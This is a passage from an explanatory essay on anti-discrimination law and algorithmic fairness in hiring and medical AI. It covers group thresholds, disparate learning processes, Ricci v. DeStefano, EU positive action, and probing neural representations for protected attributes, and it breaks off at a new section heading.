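The EU's data protection law separately restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment and credit scoring systems as high-risk. Once its rules for these systems apply, developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

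## Whether reducing disparate impact requires disparate treatment

The employer in the worked example could immediately narrow the gap in selection rates by lowering the threshold for group B. Because that is plainly treatment disparity, many developers have tried to get the same result from a screener that never receives the protected attribute. Lipton and colleagues argue in four steps that this approach is usually a mistake.

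1. Among all rules with a given gap in selection rates, the most accurate one uses a separate threshold for each group.
2. A rule that does not receive the protected attribute can match that accuracy only by making the same decisions.
3. If the other features fully reveal the attribute, a blind rule can make those decisions, but it is then applying group thresholds in disguise.
4. If the features reveal the attribute only partly, the blind rule favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group. It loses accuracy and can harm members of the group it was meant to help.

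### The group-threshold theorem

Let *p*(*x*, *s*) be the probability that an applicant from group *s* with features *x* is qualified. Without a constraint on disparate impact, the most accurate rule selects every applicant for whom this probability is above 0.5.

To shrink the gap, the employer must reject some people from A whom this rule would select, or select some people from B whom it would reject. If an applicant has a 55% chance of being qualified, selecting them is right 55% of the time and rejecting them is right 45% of the time, so rejecting them loses 0.1 correct decisions on average. Rejecting an applicant with a 90% chance loses 0.8. The employer therefore loses the least accuracy by first changing decisions about applicants whose chances are closest to 0.5, which raises A's threshold and lowers B's. If the groups are the same size, the thresholds move equally far, for example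 to 0.55 and 0.45. If B is smaller, its threshold moves further, because each extra person selected from B does more to close the gap.

The theorem compares this rule with a blind rule that selects the same share of A, *q*(A), and the same share of B, *q*(B). The blind rule is less accurate unless the two rules make identical decisions.

The proof is short. Let *d* be 1 for people the rule selects and 0 for everyone else. The rule's expected accuracy is

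1 − E[*Y*] + 2 × E[ *d* × (*p*(*X*, *S*) − 0.5) ].

Only the last term depends on the rule, and it grows with the probabilities of the people selected. Once *q*(A) and *q*(B) are fixed, the most accurate rule selects the people with the highest probabilities in each group, which amounts to one threshold per group. A blind rule with the same two selection rates selects the same number of people from each group. Wherever its choices differ, it replaces someone whose probability is above the group's threshold with someone whose probability is below it, and each replacement lowers accuracy.

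The proof assumes that no applicants tie at a threshold and that the employer knows the true probabilities, which no employer does. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make these probabilities hard to estimate. If the labels are biased, a rule may appear to lose accuracy only because its decisions differ from the ratings of managers who underrated group B.

The theorem describes only the most accurate rule possible at a given gap, and most real screeners are less accurate than that. The work on model multiplicity found that retraining can sometimes narrow a gap without reducing accuracy or using group thresholds, so reducing an impact disparity does not always require treatment disparity. Once retraining can no longer do this, though, an employer who wants to narrow the gap further with the smallest loss of accuracy needs to know each applicant's group.

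### Disparate learning processes

A disparate learning process uses a protected attribute, such as race, to train a model, but the finished model does not take that attribute as an input. Kleinberg and colleagues call the training algorithm the trainer and the finished model the screener. Some of these methods change the training data, such as by relabeling some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted. Others penalize unequal selection rates during training or limit how strongly the model's score may correlate with the attribute. Kim writes in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that several vendors of hiring software advertise that they use such methods, probably to signal that they comply with the law.

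The finished screener does not take the protected attribute *S* as an input. But suppose the other features determine it exactly, so that *S* = *h*(*X*) for some function *h*. Then any rule *f*(*x*, *s*) that uses the attribute can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), which uses only the features and makes the same decisions about everyone. A powerful enough trainer will find the group thresholds this way, because they are the best solution to its training problem. Lipton and colleagues conclude that such a screener should be no less suspect as disparate treatment than one that uses the attribute directly. They also point out that developers have a perverse incentive to add features that are irrelevant to the job but help reveal who is a woman, because doing so can improve the results.

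Features rarely reveal the protected attribute perfectly, but a rich representation can come close. Experiments have found this kind of disguised group treatment in neural networks that classify photographs of faces.

### Hair length in place of sex

Lipton and colleagues used an artificial hiring record to show what happens when the proxies are imperfect. It contains 2,000 applicants, about half of them women. The women have 5 years of work experience on average and the men 11. The women also have longer hair, averaging 17.5 on a scale from 0 to 35, against 7.8 for the men. Past hiring depended only on experience:

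P(hired) = 1 / (1 + exp(25.5 − 2.5 × years)).

An applicant with 9 years of experience had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had a 99% chance. These formulas imply that the employer hired roughly 54% of the men and 15% of the women.

An ordinary classifier trained on 70% of these records selected applicants by experience and ignored hair length. Lipton and colleagues then applied a disparate learning process that Zafar and colleagues designed. Among the test applicants, the resulting classifier nearly equalized the hiring rates, with the women's rate at 105% of the men's. Experience and hair length were the only features available, so long hair could offset less experience under the new rule.

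Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have had under the old rule, because their hair was short. Some long-haired men gained jobs their experience would not have earned them. Within each sex, the new rule could select a less experienced applicant over a more experienced one because of hair length. Separate experience thresholds for men and women would have selected the most experienced people of each sex, and no woman would have lost a job.

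Few employers would knowingly score hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Faculty had approved men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's approvals to rejections. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, only weakly predicted sex. Given a random woman and a random man, a model trained to predict sex from these features rated the woman as more likely to be female 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

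Without correction, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The disparate learning process raised this to at most 77.6%. It took places away from 43 students, 5 of them women whose applications resembled those of men. Many of the students who gained places were men whose applications resembled those of women. Group thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

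Results on five public datasets were similar. The table gives the selection rate of the protected group as a percentage of the other group's rate. Lipton and colleagues set the thresholds to match the accuracy of the disparate learning process.

| Prediction (protected attribute) | No correction | Disparate learning process | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
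| Response to marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departures (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departures (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Some of these differences come from the particular method, which is an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy. On the credit data, it made both the accuracy and the ratio worse. A better disparate learning process might come closer to matching the thresholds, but by the theorem it cannot beat the best ones. Any blind rule that raises women's selection rate by using imperfect proxies will tend to pass over women who lack those proxies, so the harm to short-haired women does not depend on the approximation being poor.

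### The ban on separate cutoff scores

In employment, group thresholds closely resemble the "different cutoff scores" that Congress banned for employment-related tests in 1991 (the ban is now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code).

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) traces the ban to a dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery, a Labor Department test that by the late 1980s was the most widely used employment test in the country. The department expected raw scores to lead to racially unequal referrals, so it ranked each candidate only against others of the same race. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. This practice, called race-norming, became one of the main controversies over the 1991 amendments, and Congress ended the practice.

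The ban applies even when separate standards would be more accurate. Bent imagines a fire department whose written exam predicts success well for white candidates and badly for others, while its field test does the reverse. Weighting the two tests differently by race would improve the predictions but would still be illegal. Courts have been more lenient about sex and physical fitness. One court allowed a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, reasoning that men and women differ physiologically and the two standards were equally demanding.

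Whether a résumé screener counts as an "employment related test" is unsettled. Bent argues that it does not, because Congress wrote "employment practice" elsewhere in the same statute but chose a narrower term here, and because the debates were about ability tests. On Bent's reading, the ban would not stop an employer with a valid affirmative action plan from requiring a 3.0 grade average of white applicants and 2.75 of minority applicants. Kim also thinks a model using historical data might fall outside the ban, because applicants do not perform any assigned task.

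The textual argument is reasonable, but an employer would take a considerable risk by relying on it. A screener scores each applicant and compares the score with a cutoff, which is very close to what Congress prohibited. Even if that ban does not apply, the general prohibition on disparate treatment still does, and Kim expects courts to scrutinize any method that uses race to set the proportions of people selected.

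### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The most important case on correcting a disparate impact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Many had studied for months at their own expense. To avoid racial bias, the contractor that wrote the exams interviewed a disproportionately large number of minority firefighters when it analyzed the jobs and put two minority assessors on each three-person panel for the oral part.

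White candidates still did better. All ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain vacancies, seven were white and two were Hispanic. After a long public argument, the city's civil service board split 2–2 on whether to certify the results, so the city did not use them. Several firefighters who had passed then sued.

The city replied that it was trying to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit, and the lower courts accepted this. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The majority held that, however good the city's objective, it had rejected the results "because the higher scoring candidates were white", which was disparate treatment unless the law supplied a justification. Fear of a lawsuit could justify it only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would be liable for disparate impact. Unequal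 pass rates alone were not enough, since the exams were job related and the city could not point to an equally valid alternative that it had refused.

The Court left open whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution. In a separate opinion, Justice Scalia predicted that disparate impact and equal protection would eventually conflict.

*Ricci* clearly limits what an employer can do after a screener has scored real applicants. If the employer throws out the scores because too few people from B passed, it does much what New Haven did. People have disagreed ever since about whether the case also limits what a developer can do before anyone applies.

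### Race-aware design

Bent thinks that reducing disparate impact does require disparate treatment. Someone who trains a model only to find good employees may have no discriminatory purpose, but someone who adds a fairness constraint has deliberately brought race into the process. Bent would test for causation by removing the constraint, running the program again and checking whether the plaintiff would have been hired. Bent nevertheless defends such constraints as a form of affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that addressed a clear imbalance, did not unnecessarily harm other workers and were temporary. The employer in *Johnson* had promoted a woman whom interviewers rated at 73 over a man rated at 75, at a time when women held none of its 238 skilled jobs.

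Kim argues that this defense concedes too much, because a court should ask whether a race-aware method discriminates against anyone before asking whether it is justified. Employers have always been free to revise unfair procedures, and future applicants have no right to the old ones. The majority in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". It also mentioned the contractor's race-conscious precautions with apparent approval. On Kim's reading, the Court objected to the harm to particular people who had prepared for an exam that the city had promised to use. Xiang and Raji note that most uses of algorithms lack this feature.

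Lower courts have given Kim some support. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man lost a job to a woman after the employer advertised nationally to attract a more diverse pool, and the court held that facing more competitors was not a legal injury. In a 2013 case from Buffalo, a white candidate lost a promotion after the city replaced its exam. A federal appeals court ruled for the city, even assuming that the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results.

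Kim also disputes the baseline in Bent's test. Deleting the constraint shows the result under one other model, but developers could have built many equally good ones. A rejected applicant has no special claim to the model under which they would have been hired.

The hair-length experiment suggests a further problem with the test. A short-haired woman with 12 years of experience would be hired if the employer deleted the constraint, so she would pass the test. But the screener would reject a man with the same hair and experience. She lost the job because the employer considered sex, but not because of her own sex, and Title VII forbids discrimination against an individual because of "such individual's" sex. Under separate thresholds, an applicant rejected because the employer considered sex is also rejected because of their own sex, but under disparate learning processes they may not be.

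This doesn't make every race-aware method lawful, and Kim distinguishes between methods by how they use race. Collecting more data about an underrepresented group raises no problem, and neither does discarding supervisors' ratings that consistently undervalue Black employees or choosing a better outcome to predict. For example, one health care algorithm used patients' past spending to estimate their medical needs. Black patients tended to receive less care for the same illnesses, so they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced the disparity without using a different rule for Black patients.

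Kim even defends some models that receive race when they make predictions. If unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones, a model that doesn't receive race will overstate the risk for Black defendants with unstable housing. A model that receives race can correct this without being designed to produce any particular racial proportion. Kim cites Hellman, who has argued that such a model can be fairer and more accurate, and that the constitutional resistance to racial classifications "is not categorical".

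Disparate learning processes fall in between. Harned and Wallach call them a "Goldilocks" solution because they reduce bias while keeping race out of individual decisions, and compare them to the audits that employers already conduct lawfully. Kim is less sure, arguing that removing a feature is easier to defend if the developer can say what is wrong with it, for example, that it records biased customer reviews. On this view, a process that automatically adjusts a model until the proportions look right is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Kim's view seems better, because in the hair-length experiment the developer could offer no reason for rewarding long hair except that women tend to have it.

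The Office of Legal Counsel went much further in its June 2026 opinion, writing that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On this view, the victims are the members of whichever group is made worse off. A developer who chose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models because of its racial effect would therefore have committed disparate treatment, even if neither model used race.

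The opinion offers limited authority for this. *Ricci* involved discarding the scores of identifiable people. The Office also cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which the school had adopted partly to increase diversity. The refusal left in place a ruling that the policy was lawful.

The broad claim is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact case, which the Office keeps in its version of the test. Under that step, employers should adopt less discriminatory alternatives, and the obvious reason for adopting one is its racial effect. If adopting the alternative were intentional discrimination, employers would break the law whether they accepted it or refused it.

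Bent's fallback argument has weakened since 2020. It relies on the EEOC's affirmative action regulations, which the Office considers unlawful. The Office also questions whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law after the Court's more recent decisions. Public employers must also comply with the Constitution. Ho and Xiang (2020) warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that the university admissions cases already barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. These changes affect Kim's argument about design less, because it does not depend on an exception for affirmative action.

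Xiang and Raji describe an awkward side effect of the older admissions cases. Universities could consider race as one factor among many but could not assign it points, so they kept its role vague. The same approach to software would discourage developers from stating how a model uses race. Group thresholds are the easiest correction to inspect, since anyone can see how far each threshold has moved and whom it affects. They are also the easiest to challenge in court.

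### Positive action in European law

European law gives employers more room to correct disparities than American law does. A lower threshold for women is direct discrimination against men unless an exception applies, but the exceptions are wider. The EU treaty lets member states allow "specific advantages" for the underrepresented sex at work. The directives on race and on employment similarly permit positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. These provisions do not require states to act, so an employer's freedom depends largely on national law.

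The Court of Justice has set limits on employment preferences for women in a series of cases. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a German rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that gave an adequately qualified woman priority over a better-qualified man.

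A screener with group thresholds applies its preference automatically and selects some people with lower scores ahead of others with higher ones. If it made the final hiring decision, it would probably fail under these cases. In *Badeck* (2000), however, the Court accepted a German rule on interviews for public jobs in which women were underrepresented. The rule required employers to interview at least as many women as men, or every woman who met the requirements. The Court reasoned that an interview gives someone an opportunity but doesn't guarantee a job. The résumé screener also decides only who gets an interview, so an employer covered by a comparable national rule would have a good argument for a correction that Title VII might well forbid.

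Choosing a less harmful neutral practice is simpler still, since an employer defending an indirect discrimination claim must show that its practice was necessary. The practical obstacle is that a developer cannot measure or correct an ethnic disparity without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law tightly restricts processing that information. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, subject to strict safeguards.

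## When a representation encodes a protected attribute and when a model uses it

If a model has named inputs, an auditor can check whether it is blind to a protected attribute by reading the list. A photograph or an X-ray has no entry for sex that a developer could delete. The network computes features from the pixels, and some of those features may separate men from women even if nobody designed them to. A résumé screener that computes a vector from every word on the page raises the same difficulty.

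Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use one equation to explain how a network can treat groups differently without receiving the group as an input. By the rules of probability,

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = Σₛ P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *x*).

The last factor measures how clearly the image *x* reveals the person's group. If *x* reveals the group with certainty, this factor is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others, so only the rule for that group remains in the sum. A network that learns to predict as accurately as possible can then apply a separate rule to each group. If *x* reveals nothing about the group, everyone gets the same mixture of the groups' rules.

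The absence of race or sex from the inputs is therefore only weak evidence that a model does not use it, so the analysis has to examine the representation *Z*. A representation encodes a protected attribute if someone who sees only *Z* can guess the attribute better than chance. A model uses the attribute if changing only the information about it in *Z* would change the decision. A model can use an attribute only if *Z* encodes it, but it may not use every attribute that *Z* encodes.

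### What a probe can show

Researchers test for encoding with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from *Z*. They run the trained network, with its weights fixed, on data from people whose group they know, and record *Z* for each person. They then fit the probe, often a logistic regression, to some of these vectors and test it on the rest.

The usual metric is the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Accuracy is easier to misread because if 90% of the sample belongs to one group, a probe that always predicts that group is right 90% of the time.

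A probe's high score gives no information about the model's scoring rule, because the probe learns its own weights. Suppose *Z* consists of two numbers, *q* + *m* and *q* − *m*, where *q* measures an applicant's qualifications and *m* is 1 for men and −1 for women. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2*m*, which identifies everyone's sex whichever scoring rule the model uses. A scoring rule that adds the two numbers gets 2*q*, so sex cancels out. A rule that doubles the first number before adding the second gets 3*q* + *m*, so men score higher than equally qualified women.

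Glocker, Jones and colleagues make the same point with colored shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They compare a probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but may give any number of false positives.

A weak probe can miss information that a representation encodes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tried to erase sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-rays. Afterwards, a linear probe recovered sex from one set of representations with an AUROC of only 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. A linear scoring rule might be unable to use the information that only the neural network found, but a more complex model later attached to the same representations could.

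A probe's score also depends on the people in the sample, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* A perfect screener's representation could be a single number, 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for everyone else. In the worked example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. A probe that guesses A for every 1 and B for every 0 correctly classifies 60% of group A and 70% of group B, an average of 65%. If both groups had the same base rate, the probe would average 50% on the same representation. Some encoding is therefore unavoidable when groups differ in the outcome the model predicts.

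### Race and sex in medical images

In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, something expert radiologists cannot do. They also found that a probe could recover race from the features of networks they had trained only to detect disease. According to Glocker and colleagues, Gichoya's team concluded that such models were at risk of relying on race in their diagnoses.

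Later studies found the same thing more widely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, recovered age, race and sex from disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, examined 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 25 organs. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The scores for race ranged from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in skin. Jones and Glocker found that scores for sex also varied by type of image, from 0.64 in photographs of the retina to 0.99 in chest X-rays.

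The worry is that a model will take a shortcut by relying on a correlation between race and diagnosis in its training data instead of on signs of disease. But a probe can also predict race because bodies differ between groups, because a disease is more common or looks different in one group, or because hospitals scan some patients with different equipment. Avci and Achara (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated brain scans into anatomy and the contrast that depends on how the scan was made. Anatomy accounted for most of the predictability of age, sex and race.

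Differences in disease rates explain only part of the encoding. When Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, the AUROC for predicting race in the skin data fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Parikh and colleagues trained networks to detect two conditions in chest X-rays, and probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.98 even among patients with the same label. Networks still detected disease almost as well when most of this information had been removed from their representations, which suggests that the ordinary networks encoded more information about sex than they needed.

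Unequal error rates do not prove that a model uses race as a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues studied a network that labels some X-rays "no finding", so a false positive is a sick patient labeled healthy. At a single threshold for all patients, the false positive rate was 20% overall, but for Black patients it was 23% in one dataset and 25% in another. The researchers then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. The false positive rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, although some gaps between groups remained for another label, fluid around the lungs.

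This suggests that most of the "no finding" gap came from the mix of patients rather than from any use of race. The gap would still be harmful, because a hospital treats its actual patients, not a resampled set, and more of its sick Black patients would go home undiagnosed. The network could therefore have an impact disparity without a treatment disparity.

### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

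To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers have to intervene, usually by changing the representation and observing what happens to the predictions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 patient characteristics in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays and six pretrained networks. For each characteristic, they used linear regression to predict every number in *Z* from that characteristic, then subtracted the predicted values. They trained a new disease classifier on what remained and recorded how far its AUROC fell. The table gives averages for three of the characteristics.

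| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Fall in AUROC for detecting disease after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to recover and mattered most. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the disease explained about half of the variation in these falls, and how strongly *Z* encoded it explained almost nothing more. The networks' average AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups was 0.071, and removing race reduced it only to 0.070.

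These are good reasons not to infer use from a probe, but the experiment does not quite measure use as defined here. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could make up for the loss with correlated features. Two classifiers can also rank patients equally well overall and still disagree about many individuals. A near-zero drop in performance shows that a classifier can perform well without race, which is weaker than showing that an existing classifier does not use it. Kim and colleagues describe the measure as an association, not a causal estimate, and it covers only linear use.

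Askari and Golnari got a more positive result for age. They erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear probe could recover, then trained new classifiers and measured how often these misclassified sick patients as healthy. With one pretrained network, the gap in this error rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With another, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. The gap between Black and white patients also shrank with the first network, but the change was too uncertain to support a conclusion because there were only three training runs.

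Kim and colleagues had also removed age, along with two heart conditions, and saw no consistent change in the gaps between age groups. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. If a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every patient under 40, the ranking and AUROC within that group do not change, but some of those patients move across the threshold that everyone shares. Comparing AUROC by group therefore cannot detect this simplest way of treating a group differently, while comparing error rates at a threshold can.

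Jones and Glocker tested when encoded group information leads a model to harm that group. In 11 combinations of medical dataset and protected attribute, they relabeled a random quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained networks on the corrupted labels, and tested them on correct ones. Accuracy fell, mainly for the mislabeled group, when group membership was easy to predict from the images, but did not fall significantly when it was harder to predict (AUROC below 0.9). A network can learn to underdiagnose one group only if it can distinguish its members, and training on biased labels then rewards it for doing so. A hiring model trained on the judgments of managers who underrated women would likely learn the same bias if its representation is rich enough to identify them.

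Researchers can also vary the encoding during training. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) train a series of models that encode the attribute more or less strongly, and measure whether unfairness rises and falls with the encoding. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test that works without altering the representation. Researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from those contributions. This test examines the model's decisions more directly than a probe does, but it cannot distinguish use of the attribute from use of a legitimate qualification that correlates with it. For example, it would also flag a hospital's nursing license requirement if one group held fewer licenses.

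### Demographic parity made groups easier to recover

The medical networks were not trained to meet any goal about groups. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that are trained to select every group at the same rate but do not receive the group as an input when they make decisions. Such a network could meet this goal by computing a representation without the attribute, or by encoding the attribute and shifting one group's scores. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate thresholds for each group give the best accuracy for a given gap in selection rates, which is a reason to expect the second method.

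The experiments used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". Lohaus and colleagues chose nine labels and let each one in turn be the prediction target while another was the protected attribute, which makes 72 pairs. For each pair they trained 12 networks, adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

λ × (average score in one group − average score in the other)².

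A larger λ puts more pressure on the network to equalize the groups. The researchers discarded networks that had become nearly useless and trained a linear probe on the last layer of each remaining network.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ increased, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. The one exception was small and could easily have been due to chance. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, stronger pressure to treat the sexes equally made sex easier to recover from the representation, raising the probe's accuracy from about 90% to 98%.

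Most of the 72 pairs have no legal significance, since the "protected" attributes included eyeglasses and black hair, but they show that the effect is not limited to sex. The effect also appeared for race and sex in a second collection of photographs, and with an older method that changes some training labels before training.

### Two heads merged into one

A rise in the probe's accuracy shows only that the network encodes the protected attribute more strongly. To study whether a network also uses the attribute, Lohaus and colleagues built one that explicitly applies a different threshold to each group and compared its decisions with those of the penalized networks.

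The open version has two heads, which are final layers that each turn *Z* into one number. The head *f* predicts the target, such as whether to interview an applicant. The head *g* predicts the protected attribute, and its training pushes it toward 0 for one group and 1 for the other. (Here *g* is a head, not the network that computes *Z*.) The final score is

*F* = *f* + *a*₁·*g* + *a*₂,

and the network selects anyone for whom *F* is above 0. Developers choose *a*₁ and *a*₂ after training by trying many values on separate data and keeping the most accurate pair that meets their limit on the gap.

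If *g* is 1 for men and 0 for women, *a*₁ is −1 and *a*₂ is 0.6, the network selects women whose *f* is above −0.6 and men whose *f* is above 0.4. Since *f* is on the log-odds scale, these thresholds correspond to estimated probabilities of about 35% and 60%. The network therefore applies a different threshold to each sex, but it uses the sex it infers rather than the sex on record. In the photographs, *g* was correct for about 98% of people, and the results were very close to those from thresholds based on recorded sex.

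The two heads can then disappear. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in *Z* plus a constant, so *f* = *u*·*Z* + *b* and *g* = *v*·*Z* + *c*. Substituting these gives

*F* = (*u* + *a*₁*v*)·*Z* + (*b* + *a*₁*c* + *a*₂),

which is again one weighted sum plus one constant. After the merger the network has the same structure as an ordinary one and makes exactly the same decisions as the two-headed version. An auditor who receives only the merged network finds no sex variable, no second head and no second threshold. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, now offers this merger for a range of fairness criteria, so a developer can build such a network without much effort.

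### Swapping the inferred group

Lohaus and colleagues next asked whether the penalized networks behaved like the merged one. For each penalized network, they looked for values of *a*₁ and *a*₂ that made the two-headed network reproduce its decisions. In the attractiveness task, the copy matched the original about as well as a second penalized network trained from a different random starting point did. Subtracting a multiple of *g* from a penalized network's score also approximately recovered the decisions of a network trained without any penalty. The match was worse in some other tasks, including predicting who was young.

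The copy let them change one person's inferred sex without changing *f*. They replaced each person's value of *g* with the median value for the other sex and counted how many decisions changed. This swap changed up to about 30% of decisions in the penalized networks with the smallest gaps, while retraining from a different starting point changed only about 7%. The swap consistently benefited one sex and disadvantaged the other.

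This is a version of the "no direct effect" test that holds *f* fixed. It leaves out any influence of sex on *f* itself, which may be large when the target is a judgment of attractiveness.

Most of the evidence lies in how well the copy with group thresholds fits, and the figure of 30% adds less than it appears to. When each group has its own threshold, the people whose outcome depends on their group are those who score between the two thresholds. If scores in both groups are spread similarly in that region, closing a gap of 30 percentage points requires about 30% of people to score there. So once the copy fits, closing a large gap almost guarantees that many decisions would change with a person's group.

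The same arithmetic explains why the "smiling" task was inconclusive. The network labeled men and women as smiling at rates that differed by only 15 percentage points, and the penalty reduced this gap to 10. A 5-point reduction puts roughly 5% of people between the thresholds, and an effect that small is hard to distinguish from the changes caused by retraining. A good fit is weak evidence here too, because a copy without any group term would label only a few more people differently from the penalized network.

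Yet plots of the representations in the smiling task show men and women mixed together in the ordinary network and largely separate in the penalized one. The penalty changed what the network encoded, but it remained uncertain whether the network used that information.

### From similar behavior to disparate treatment

Lohaus and colleagues draw a legal conclusion in three steps.

1. Disparate treatment can rest on an inferred attribute as well as a recorded one.
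2. The two-headed network commits disparate treatment by design, because it infers each person's group and changes their score accordingly.
3. The penalized networks behave in the same way, and courts identify disparate treatment from systematic behavior, so these networks commit it too.

The first step is hard to dispute. An employer who rejects applicants because they look female in a photograph has treated them worse because of sex, whether or not anyone recorded their sex. The paper also cites *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), a case about whether a state had used location as a proxy for race when drawing a voting district. The Supreme Court left the question of motive for trial. The second step is also strong for hiring if a screener counts as an employment test, because the law bans separate cutoff scores on those tests.

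For the third step, Lohaus and colleagues rely on *Troupe v. May Department Stores*, a 1994 appeals court case. It allows a worker to prove discrimination indirectly, using evidence, "whether or not rigorously statistical", that the employer systematically treated similarly situated people better. Lohaus and colleagues regard two people as similarly situated if they have the same *f*. If one is selected and the other rejected because their values of *g* differ, the pair provides the comparison needed for this kind of proof.

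Similar behavior alone does not seem sufficient. Courts compare employees because they cannot observe a manager's reasons, and the employer may respond with a different explanation. A network's owner can get better evidence by examining and altering the network. The swap changed the copy, which has a separate representation from the penalized network's. A direct test of whether the penalized network uses sex would be to shift its own *Z* from one group's region toward the other's and record which decisions change.

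The comparison also depends on *f*. Lohaus and colleagues point out that any classifier *F* can be written as a neutral score *f* plus a group adjustment, by choosing any *a*₁ and *a*₂ and defining *f* as *F* − *a*₁·*g* − *a*₂. Being able to write a classifier this way therefore proves nothing. The argument holds only if there is reason to believe that people with equal *f* are alike in the respects that matter. If *f* came from biased labels, a woman and a man with the same *f* may not be equally qualified.

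They expect this defense to work only in very narrow circumstances. It probably applies more widely, because unreliable past decisions are one of the main reasons for choosing demographic parity. An employer who equalizes selection rates because managers underrated women can say that *f* repeats the managers' mistake. The attractiveness task, which has the clearest results, uses labels that record opinions about faces, so equal *f* means little there. However, an employer who calls its own labels biased will struggle to justify a screener trained on them.

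Lawyers had already disagreed about such methods. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building nondiscrimination into a model's initial design was safer than adjusting scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this advice depends on not knowing how the model works, and that developers lose this excuse once a copy of the model reveals the group adjustment. This is a good answer to a developer who pleads ignorance, but a weaker one to the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that applicants have no claim to the model they would have faced without the constraint. The comparison with *f* uses that model as its baseline.

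The researchers limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets. They do not expect it to hold for methods that try to remove the attribute from the representation, and they think many other fairness criteria, such as equal error rates, need not involve disparate treatment. They believe the law would have to change before developers could safely use the methods they tested to achieve demographic parity in deep networks.

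### Whether any individual was wronged

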